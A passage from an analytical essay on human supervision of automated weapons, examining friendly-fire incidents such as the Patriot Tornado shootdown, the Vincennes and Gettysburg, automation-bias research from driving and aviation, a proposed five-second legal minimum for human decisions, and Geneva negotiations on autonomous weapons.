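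| 23:25 to 23:26 | The ship fires at one jet and, about a minute later, at a second |
| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment, long before the shots, but nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The people on watch that night did not know it wasn't working, although others on the ship had known about the fault for weeks. The watch also believed that all the friendly jets had landed, and the system had tagged the two still flying as "unknown".

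The first jet's crew saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. Both ejected when the missile turned towards them, and both survived. One of them heard it explode just after his parachute opened.

That left about a minute to prevent the second shot. People called for a ceasefire, but the ship's crew ignored or did not hear the calls. The press accounts do not make clear whether the radio call came before or after the second launch. The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind after its motor had burned out. The jet escaped through its crew's actions or luck, without help from the ship.

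A longer gap between the shots would probably not have changed much. According to the investigators, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes after the first report. The second shot came after one minute, and the order would have been too late to prevent it even if the gap had been four minutes.

The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet and did not fire at it. The press accounts do not explain why.

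The Navy held the ship's captain responsible, because he decided to shoot and the information available to the ship as a whole did not support that decision. But the investigators wrote that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. In the 45 days before it, the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven with the strike group whose aircraft it was supposed to recognise. The Navy later found that the identification problem affected other ships too. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use.

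### Four minutes on the *Vincennes*

The cruiser *Vincennes* also had Aegis, and its radar data were correct when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for both civilian and military aircraft, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. It appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The captain decided to fire at 10:51, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

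The crew thought the aircraft was a fighter descending towards them. It was an airliner, and the Aegis display correctly showed it climbing. Bode and Watts trace the mistake partly to a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first assigned it 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was using for it. The captain did not know about the switch. The system meanwhile gave 4474 to a Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy aircraft descending.

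Accounts differ on how much Aegis got right. Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. The Pentagon's 1988 investigation, as Bode and Watts cite it, found that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type and left that to human judgement. The official account is probably more reliable on what the equipment could do, so the data were right about the aircraft's height and course, but people had to identify it.

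The officer in charge of air defence could have caught the altitude error by looking at the display, but did not. The crew also sent radio warnings and took the silence as a sign of hostile intent. The airliner's pilots probably did not answer because they were not listening to those channels.

The *Sides* received the same radar data over a link, and its captain concluded that the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker. Specialists on the *Sides* recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. A little more time before the decision to fire might therefore have helped, if the *Sides* had passed the finding on and the *Vincennes* had believed it. Aegis has a long-range radar partly to give crews that time, but the *Vincennes* was too close to the airport to benefit from it.

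More time does not always lead to a better decision. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy's commanders then gave captains in the region more freedom to fire first. In signal detection terms, the *Stark* was a miss. The new rules lowered the threshold for shooting, which made a false alarm like the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 more likely.

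### Sorting the causes

Machines, people and organisations all contributed to most of these accidents.

| Accident | Machine | People | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohatlha | A mechanical fault turned the gun and fired it | None established | Other guns stood where this one could hit them |
| Tornado | Broad missile criteria, and a transponder fault without a warning | The crew accepted the wrong symbol | Missing codes and radios, and training to fire early |
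| F/A-18 | A false missile track, and automatic fire once a launcher was ready | The director gave an order without allowing for the mode | An improvised safeguard that depended on everyone knowing the mode |
| *Gettysburg* | Faulty identification equipment and data link | The captain fired, and nobody ordered a halt in time | Little joint training, and unreported faults |
| *Vincennes* | A track number that changed without the captain knowing | The crew misread the altitude and the silence | Looser rules for firing after the *Stark* |

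The middle column is the easiest to fill in, but it is also the one most easily misread. The Patriot crews made mistakes in that they destroyed friendly aircraft, although they did what their instructors had taught them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the Tornado's attackers and concluded that they had followed the rules of engagement.

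The same official account attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shot, but listed the failure as one of eight contributory factors. Another was that the criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have excluded a descending Tornado before any person had to judge it, but they could also have missed a real missile that flew unusually.

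### A crew in name only

Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. An operator who cannot judge when the machine is wrong will let it proceed, even with a working switch to intervene.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a target. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and airliners. In its first years, Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Then the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, believed it had worked very well, and afterwards reduced its crews' training and experience level.

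The mode also limited what even a good crew could do. Hawley describes it as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement under way.

Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 accidents, he gave it to the head of the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own prediction, but the Army's board also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking, and said the Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. Some years later, the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

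Hawley recommends better training but doubts that it would solve the problem. After 2003 the Army taught crews how to question the system's classifications and included cases like the two accidents. But it did not substantially lengthen the courses, and it kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made similar mistakes. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and that it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

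### Whether the problem is air defence itself

Bode and Watts catalogued automated functions in 28 air defence systems and examined several accidents, including the *Vincennes* and the two Patriot shootings. They argue that human control over these weapons has become "meaningless" in some situations. They also argue that armed forces have come to treat this minimal human role as normal, which could weaken any future treaty that requires meaningful human control.

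In automatic mode, five of the close-range systems in the catalogue can reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. In January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 missile unit near Tehran accidentally shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. By the Iranian account, the operator had a similarly short time to decide, about ten seconds, and tried to get permission but could not reach superiors. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode, although the official claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests manual.

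But several of the accidents happened when crews had a minute or more, so lack of time cannot fully explain them. The three conditions Bode and Watts set for meaningful control fit the evidence better. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system instead of just trusting it. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. Their training had not covered false alarms, they lacked the wider air picture, and their instructors had told them to trust the machine.

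The catalogue shows what the weapons can do but not how well their crews supervise them, and the case studies include only failures. This evidence is enough to support Bode and Watts's claim that control can be meaningless "in some situations", but it does not show how common those situations are or whether a differently run force could avoid them.

### Aegis crews and Patriot crews

Kahn and colleagues argue that how a force operates its weapons makes a considerable difference. Aegis and the Patriot have similar automatic functions, but the Navy and the Army trained their crews to use them differently.

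Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and its training material warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human.

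If two forces can run similar weapons so differently, automation alone does not determine what crews do, and poor supervision is partly a choice. The comparison is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach prevents accidents. The *Vincennes* crew trusted a wrong interpretation over accurate data, and Kahn and colleagues concede that neither approach is safe from mishaps. In December 2024, a month after they published their comparison, the Navy's *Gettysburg* fired at friendly jets.

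The Navy's 1991 manual encourages scepticism about the equipment, but it also includes the rule that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who follow this rule distrust the equipment and still fire. Teaching a crew to doubt its machine therefore does not make the crew more likely to hold fire, unless they also learn what to do when they doubt it.

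The comparison also rests on very few accidents. Patriot crews had to defend against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for people to intervene, so some of the difference between the services may come from their targets rather than their doctrine.

### The shots that crews did not fire

Like aviation accident files, weapon accident files leave out the successes, in this case the times someone stopped a wrong shot. In the 2003 Iraq War, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. The other nine destroyed Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties over the same battlefield. Patriots therefore destroyed about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

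Neither figure measures how well crews caught the system's errors. That would require knowing how many times a Patriot labelled a friendly aircraft or empty sky as a missile, and how many times the crew rejected the label. Crews stopped 95% of the possible wrong shots if there were 40 such labels, but none if there were only two.

There were certainly more than two. A reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries in the war, quoted by Bode and Watts, described operators seeing false missile tracks and friendly aircraft labeled as missiles, and wondering which were real. US crews fired only 11 times, so they must have held fire on most of these, although some tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide. Hawley mentions similar reports of near misses from the 1991 war.

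The Register (2004) describes what may be a successful intervention. A reporter recalls a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, running into a Patriot command post and shouting "Don't shoot!" This got the crew's attention, but it is unclear whether they would otherwise have fired.

The technician came from outside the room and could alert the crew by opening a door. The people who recognised the other errors were also often outside the firing crew. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shooting, they included a staff lawyer and the aircrews under attack. In 1988 they were aboard the *Sides*, and in 2003 one was the F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot's radar. Such people have information the crew lacks, or at least have not already accepted the crew's interpretation, but they can stop a weapon only if the crew hears them in time and believes them.

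## Whether driving and aviation findings apply to weapons

Nobody has published data on how long trained crews take to notice and stop a weapon that fails silently, so people who write about weapons borrow evidence from driving and aviation. Researchers call this transfer: using a finding from one setting to predict what will happen in another. Driving and aviation research could supply four things, and each requires a different degree of similarity between the settings.

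| What might transfer | Example | What must be true of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | People check a machine less when it has worked well | Weapon crews have the same kind of attention as other people |
| The direction of an effect | An alarm makes people respond sooner | Nothing about the weapon reverses the effect |
| A lower bound on time | Nobody understands a scene in under three seconds | No weapon task is easier than the one in the study |
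| The number of seconds | Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average | The tasks match in everything that affects response time |

Evidence that missile crews become complacent the way drivers do supports the first row of this table but not the last.

### The argument and its premises

Breaking Defense (2017) made the case that the findings apply to weapons by treating the Patriot shootings of 2003, a Tesla crash and the loss of Air France 447 as one problem, in which people could not switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it. It quoted an American general, Michael Vane, who described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". An engineer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky said that when designers can't automate something, they hand control back to a person, who may have no chance of success.

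Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The same limits on attention, memory and reaction apply to everyone who supervises a machine.
2. Supervising a weapon shares the features that determine response time with supervising a car or an aircraft.
3. So weapon supervisors respond in about the same time as drivers and pilots.

There is good evidence that people have the same limits whether they are driving, flying or operating weapons. Kahn and colleagues found automation bias among Tesla drivers, airline pilots and missile crews, and expertise did not remove it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot and reported driving past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

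The mechanism also appears in medicine. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and during a real malfunction one of them pressed it again and repeated an overdose. This is an opinion article, but its inference to weapons is reasonable because a prompt to approve a target is just as easy to confirm by habit if the targets are nearly always right.

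None of this evidence shows how many seconds an operator needs to intervene. Scharre chose the three accidents for Breaking Defense because they fit a pattern, so they can't show how long people usually take. Kahn and colleagues left time pressure, task difficulty, workload and stress out of their comparison, although these probably have the most influence on response time. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is more cautious. It concludes from civilian robots, autopilots and self-driving cars that a supervisor needs situation awareness, enough time and a means of intervening. These conditions apply equally to a factory robot and a missile battery because they don't specify how much time is enough.

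The premise about shared features is much weaker. The average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected vary by a factor of almost 30 with urgency and other conditions, although all the drivers had the same human limits. According to Claims Journal (2017), Eriksson and Stanton cautioned designers against designing ordinary handovers around data from emergencies. If results from urgent handovers don't apply to calm ones in the same car, they are unlikely to apply to a missile console without adjustment.

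The conclusion also depends on what "about the same" means. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the median operator stopped a weapon in three seconds, and 15% of responses missed a five-second deadline. If the true median for a weapon were 4.5 seconds, 42% would miss the deadline, and if it were six seconds, 64% would. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would be respectable in most of psychology, but here it could hide the fact that most responses come too late.

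### Where the tasks differ

A driver should avoid a large object in the lane whether it is a lorry or a fallen tree, but a weapon supervisor has to decide whose aircraft a track represents, and its course and speed may not show this. Having to identify the target makes responses slower and failures harder to notice. Another part of the supervisor's job is easier, because someone who stops a gun doesn't have to aim it afterwards, while drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. Equipment can also speed up identification. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian defence research report, describes an American device that queries a vehicle and gets an answer in less than a second.

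Weapon crews, unlike drivers, face enemies who study the weapon in order to fool it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites researchers who put pieces of tape on a stop sign and got an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit. An enemy could cause such errors when the crew is busiest. The enemy can also corrupt the evidence that would reveal an error. Bryant and Smith note that an opponent might fake a friendly reply to an electronic query, so a crew that receives a genuine one may doubt it. Both effects slow the supervisor down and make failures harder to catch. A person who looks at the taped sign still sees a stop sign, so a supervisor could catch this kind of error, but only if shown the camera picture and not just the software's label.

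The effect of the crews is less clear. Armed forces select and train them, which should shorten their response to failures they have rehearsed. But airline pilots, who are also selected and trained, struggled when a familiar emergency appeared in an unfamiliar way. A second crew member may spot what the first one missed, though discussing it takes time. Experience can also delay an intervention, as it did among the robot operators who waited to see whether the robot would free itself. In *Leading the Convoy*, military and civilian participants experienced the same simulated situation differently and made different decisions. This is a reason not to use students to predict what soldiers will do, but it doesn't show whether soldiers or civilians would stop a faulty weapon sooner.

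Drivers who brake learn at once whether the car is slowing down, but a missile crew may not learn for days, or ever, that it hit a friendly aircraft. Laboratory volunteers also get feedback sooner than such crews do. After every clip, Lu and colleagues showed participants the cars' true positions next to the ones they had chosen. Feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers stay attentive, so crews who get little of it will probably notice fewer failures than the experiments suggest, and will have less reason to doubt their own judgement.

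Remote supervisors have further disadvantages. A driver can feel the car swerve, but a drone's supervisor gets information only through the data link, and after a delay. The delay slows intervention and can also cause new mistakes, because a friendly vehicle may have moved since the image on the screen was captured. These disadvantages hardly matter for the crew of a gun on their own ship.

The remaining difference is that many weapons have no safe state like a car stopped at the roadside, so the operator of a defensive weapon has a reason to hesitate before stopping it. Aircraft are more like weapons in this respect, since a pilot can't stop in mid-air either. The reason to hesitate disappears when a weapon is attacking something harmless, because ceasing fire is then usually safe.

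Most of these differences make a weapon harder to supervise than a car. Driving times are not necessarily a minimum for weapons, however, because an operator with a hand next to the stop button may well be faster than a driver who has to put down a tablet. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who looked at an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. When they could look as long as they liked, they detected 98% and 74%. Trained people can thus recognise some things very fast, but their accuracy depends heavily on how hard the image is. Physical limits, such as the 200 milliseconds it takes to press a button when a light flashes, apply to any task, but they do not establish a general minimum time for understanding a situation.

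### The price of a wrong stop

Costs can change the time a supervisor needs even if nothing else about the task changes. Suppose a ship's defence system is about to fire, and the operator suspects that the target is a friendly aircraft. Let *p* be the probability that the shot is an error. If the operator stops the weapon, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × the cost of wrongly stopping. If the weapon fires, the expected loss is *p* × the cost of wrongly firing. Stopping is the better choice only if

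*p* > cost of wrongly stopping ÷ (cost of wrongly stopping + cost of wrongly firing)

If wrongly stopping the system risks the lives of 300 sailors and wrongly letting it fire risks those of two aircrew, the operator should stop it only when more than 99.3% sure (300 ÷ 302) that the aircraft is friendly. An operator who is 95% sure should therefore let it fire.

That result assumes that a real missile would kill everyone on board. If the ship's other defences would intercept nine missiles out of ten, wrongly stopping the weapon would lead to 30 deaths on average, and the threshold would fall to 94%. The rule counts only lives and weights them equally. A navy might also consider the loss of the ship, or the consequences of shooting down another country's airliner.

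If one engagement in 1,000 is faulty, as in the earlier example, the odds are 999 to 1 against an error before the operator has looked at anything. To reach the 99.3% threshold, the operator needs evidence that is about 150,000 times as likely to come from a faulty engagement as from a sound one (999 × 300 ÷ 2). If each second of checking brings evidence that triples the odds of an error, the operator needs about 11 seconds to be sure enough to stop the weapon.

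The result reverses for an attack that can wait. If a drone is circling over a parked lorry that might be carrying 20 civilians, calling off the attack gives up only a chance to destroy the lorry, which the commander values at a fifth of a life. Calling it off is now justified once the probability that civilians are aboard exceeds 0.2 ÷ 20.2, or about 1%. With the same starting odds and the same rate of checking, the operator needs about two seconds to reach that threshold. The operator can also hold fire and keep looking, so there is no deadline.

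Driving is more like the parked lorry case. Braking for something that turns out to be a plastic bag usually does little harm, so a driver can reasonably act on a glance. Driving times therefore probably underestimate how long an operator needs before stopping a defensive weapon, even if the operator sees and thinks exactly as a driver does. For attacks that can wait, the harm from stopping by mistake gives no reason to expect slower responses than in a car.

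The invented rate of tripling the odds every second also assumes that new evidence keeps arriving. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a screen that kept showing the same wrong symbol, which gave them no new evidence.

Experimenters also influence, sometimes unintentionally, how participants weigh the risk of shooting a friendly soldier against the risk of missing an enemy. In Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, participants worried so much about shooting friendly soldiers that they became too cautious. For the main experiments, the researchers told participants that enemy fighters were planning to attack an orphanage. The results apply to people who believe that missing an enemy could lead to children's deaths, and crews with other priorities may behave differently.

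Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes a hypothetical naval officer whose AI system is 94% confident that an enemy attack craft is closing on a carrier group. If that score is accurate, the chance of error is 6%, and the officer should hold fire only if wrongly firing is at least 16 times as bad as wrongly holding. The officer could apply that rule in a few seconds. Checking whether the 94% is accurate would take much longer, and the organization warns that AI targeting systems can be confident but wrong in conditions unlike their training data.

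### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal appears in *Hands on the Trigger*, a report by the group's policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik. The five seconds would start when the machine recommends an attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, with notice to Congress. The rule would not cover systems that cannot wait that long, such as active protection systems on vehicles, defences against rockets and mortars, and other weapons that intercept incoming munitions.

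The proposal mainly concerns approving attacks, because the group wants human authorisation to be the norm and full autonomy to be an exception that someone has to justify. The operator would get a prompt and then have time to judge it. Five seconds might be enough to judge a prompt but far too short to notice a failure that comes without one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says the five-second figure is "not arbitrary". It falls between lower and upper limits that the group draws from two experiments, cited in a footnote in the report. The lower limit, about three seconds, comes from a driving study by Lu and colleagues. The group reads the study as showing that people can't build even minimal situation awareness in less time, and that they gain little after about seven seconds. It calls such driving research "a close civilian analog" to weapons, given how little research exists on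 weapons themselves. The upper limit, ten seconds, comes from Bryant and Smith, and the group describes it as the point after which waiting longer can have real disadvantages.

Participants in that study rebuilt traffic scenes from memory. They did not have to judge a recommendation, choose an action or stop anything. The three-second figure is for remembering which lane each car was in, and the seven-second figure is for remembering the number of cars and their layout. People who had only one second did worse, but they still perceived the scene.

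Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. They may be the closest match to air defence, where it can matter greatly whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. In a small preliminary study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they knew enough to take over safely. They generally needed no more than 12 seconds, and the minimum was three. The same research could therefore support a legal minimum of three, seven, 12 or 20 seconds, depending on what the operator has to understand.

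*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues, found that drivers needed eight seconds' warning. By that standard, five seconds would be too short even for a car.

The combat identification study fits the proposal even less well. Bryant and Smith had 24 volunteers, mostly defence research staff and students, guard a checkpoint in a modified version of the video game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. They had to shoot enemies and spare friendly soldiers, whose positions appeared on a handheld map. In two of the four rounds, the map lagged ten seconds behind events. In those rounds, participants shot friendly soldiers significantly more often but still hit over 90% of the enemies.

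Those ten seconds were the age of the information on the map, not the time people had to decide. Bryant and Smith call the ten-second figure "somewhat arbitrary", though military exercises had used it as a target for updating such maps. They did not analyse response times, because they couldn't tell when a participant had first seen a soldier. The experiment therefore sets no upper limit on how long an operator should wait. It might support waiting, if the wait brings a more recent map.

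Participants in the experiment made the extra mistakes even in the round where the researchers had told them about the lag, so knowing that a display is out of date may not be enough to stop people relying on it. However, every participant did the round without the warning first, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a benefit of the warning.

The proposal also relies on the Tornado shooting, stating that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds. The source it cites, Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, does not give that figure. If the British inquiry's estimate of one minute is right, the crew had far more time than the proposed minimum and still fired.

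Neither experiment measured how the share of wrong attacks that operators stop changes as the window gets longer, or how many sound attacks they also stop. Assessing the proposal requires both measurements.

### The case for a rough floor

Americans for Responsible Innovation has a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. The five seconds is a minimum, and commanders could require more where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. The group concedes that time alone doesn't guarantee good judgement, which also takes training, a display that explains the recommendation, and commanders who expect operators to question it. It argues that none of these help an operator who has no time to think. Current policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time, so an operator who has merely glanced at a recommendation may satisfy it. Even a rough minimum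 would rule out the worst cases.

The case for setting a minimum time is stronger than the case for setting it at five seconds. Lawmakers often have to choose a number that science can't determine exactly. Nobody can prove that a speed limit of 50 km/h is better than one of 48, but a road still needs a limit. The five-second rule would also have the benefit of requiring anyone who wants to remove the human decision to justify it, whether the right figure is four seconds or eight.

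A rough figure can still do harm if people assume it is sufficient. Aircraft manufacturers made a similar mistake when they treated the delay in autopilot tests as a prediction of how fast pilots respond. A contractor required to provide five seconds may design for exactly five and then say the weapon meets the legal standard for human judgement. The risk would be smaller if lawmakers acknowledged in the law that the figure is a political choice and required a measured time for each weapon.

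The exclusions create a different difficulty because they would exempt interceptions of incoming munitions. In 2003 the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the *Gettysburg* also fired at friendly jets that its crew took for cruise missiles. If the exemption depends on how the system or its crew classifies the target, a misidentification can remove the safeguard when it is needed. Congress could avoid this by exempting only weapons that physically cannot hit a crewed aircraft, but a Patriot would then need a waiver to defend a base against ballistic missiles.

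The proposal also leaves a gap because it measures time per recommendation. If ten recommendations arrive together and their five-second windows run at the same time, one operator has half a second for each. Under a rule that guaranteed five seconds of an operator's attention for each target, the operator would need 50 seconds to review the same ten. That rule would burden the military much more, but it would be much closer to what the group says it wants.

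Opponents are more likely to complain that five seconds is too long. The group admits that the delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed. It replies that American systems already cope with delays from slow links and buffered data. This is only partly reassuring, because the new delay would add to the existing ones.

Small Wars Journal (2026) questions whether the last few seconds before a shot are the right place for human judgement. Its example is a commander who authorises a weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour, within set boundaries and under set rules. The commander has then already decided where, when and against whom the weapon may act, whereas the person asked to approve each shot may have been awake for 18 hours and be under fire. The objection is sound for a desert area that contains only tanks. It is weaker when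 the commander's information can go out of date within the hour, because the original judgement did not take into account a bus that arrives after 40 minutes.

Congress has since considered other ways to require human control. In June 2026 the group's president and the heads of two allied organisations asked the armed services committees to put human control of lethal decisions into the annual defence bill (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*). In July three members of the House introduced a bill that would require human oversight or approval of intentional lethal attacks by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons, but exempt missile defence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. This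 check could take much longer than five seconds, but it addresses the problem faced by the Tornado's attackers, who had time but no independent evidence.

### Experiments that would test transfer

To test most directly whether takeover times from driving apply to weapons, researchers could use the statistical model of those times to predict how quickly crews should respond at a weapon console. They would publish the prediction and then make the simulated weapon fail. If the model predicted two seconds and crews took six, the times would not transfer. The direction of the effects still might, if crews, like drivers, responded faster with an alarm and slower with their hands full.

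In a second design, each crew member would supervise both a simulated car and a simulated weapon, which would fail in comparable ways. If people took about twice as long to respond at the weapon console across many kinds of failure, researchers could use that ratio to estimate response times for weapons from the large body of driving research. A single conversion factor would not work if the ratio ranged from one to ten.

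To find out why the times differ, researchers would have to change one feature at a time. They could keep the console and the failure the same while varying the consequences of a wrong stop, the delay in the link, the feedback after each engagement, or the presence of an opponent who tries to deceive the crew. Testing military crews and students on the same task would show how well students, who cost less to recruit, can substitute for military crews.

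The five-second proposal needs a simpler experiment. Operators would judge a mix of right and wrong recommendations within windows of 3, 5, 7, 10 or 20 seconds, and researchers would count how many right and wrong attacks they stopped. If a longer window raised the share of wrong attacks stopped from 60% to 75%, detecting that difference reliably would take about 150 people per window, assuming each judged only one wrong attack. Because participants are prompted for each decision, they could each judge many recommendations, and researchers would need fewer people. But wrong recommendations would have to stay rare, or participants would be more alert than a real crew.

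Existing experiments offer solutions to some of the practical problems. A weapon study could follow Samuel and colleagues and look for the shortest warning that lets supervisors do as well as people who choose every target by hand. Bryant and Smith were unable to analyse response times, but an eye tracker, or a key that participants press when they first see a target, would solve this by separating the time it takes to notice a target from the time it takes to identify it. Researchers would not have to build such a test from nothing, because Bryant and Smith's work is part of a body of Canadian research on the human side of combat identification, which Bryant (2009) summarised in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

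## Rules and designs for cases where time is short

Nobody has measured how long crews take to stop a failing weapon, so designers and lawmakers have to design weapons and write rules without that number. They can try to preserve the supervisor's chance to intervene or rely less on intervention, and most rules do some of both.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive of 2023 governs the American armed forces. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which has worked in Geneva on elements of an international agreement on these weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members had provisionally agreed on the December 2025 wording, on the understanding that nothing was final until they agreed on everything.

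| Response | US directive of 2023 | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a way to intervene | Operators can activate and deactivate functions | Timely deactivation, unless the weapon can stop itself |
| Decide earlier | Time and area limits that match the commander's intentions | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Let the weapon stop itself | It ends the engagement or asks the operator if it can't keep within its limits | Self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation |
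| Slow the weapon or require approval | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Improve displays and training | Understandable controls, feedback on system status, trained operators | Understandable controls, training, measures against automation bias |
| Test and certify | Realistic tests, and senior review of some weapons | Legal reviews and realistic tests |

### Keeping a way to intervene

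A stop control is most valuable when the weapon runs for a long time, its communication link works and the attack can be delayed. The operator can then react to something nobody foresaw at launch, such as a bus that joins a column of military lorries. The main objection to a stop control is that the operator may have neither the time nor the link to use it. The link is also a weakness, since an enemy who learns to fake the stop command can switch the weapon off.

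The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" but sets no limit on how long the weapon may take to respond.

The GGE on LAWS draft is looser. Under it, states "should" ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft doesn't define "timely". Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can reach after launch would satisfy this measure if it destroyed itself after an hour. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement dated 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep the provision on deactivation.

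Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, which demands more than an off switch. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore objected that this phrase seemed to impose constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

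Norway replied that the wording did not require constant direct control. It read the wording to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon at that time. Norway also cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which can require a new assessment when circumstances change.

Singapore is right about single engagements, since a fast sea-skimming missile may leave a crew about ten seconds to respond. But a crew that cannot stop the first shot can often still switch the system to manual before the next. Under Norway's reading, a ship's gun has to meet few requirements while only missiles are approaching. That reading is harder to apply if an airliner appears during an engagement, because the law may then require a reassessment that nobody has time to make. The earlier decision to use automatic mode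 near an air route is what matters in that case.

Israel opposed any wording that suggests continuous supervision. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Pakistan saw a gap in relying on decisions made in advance, because a commander could satisfy the rule by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

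The Red Cross told the meeting that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. By this test, a crew with a stop button lacks control if it cannot tell a friendly jet from a missile. A drone without a receiver might pass if the person launching it can anticipate and limit what it will hit. The accidents support this test, because several crews had a working way to hold fire and it did not help them. But the test depends on people predicting what the weapon will do, and supervisors are there partly to handle failures that nobody predicted.

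The group's chair later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Until then, delegates could still change the December draft wording on deactivation. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries backed the agreed text.

In November 2026 the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

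### Deciding before the weapon starts

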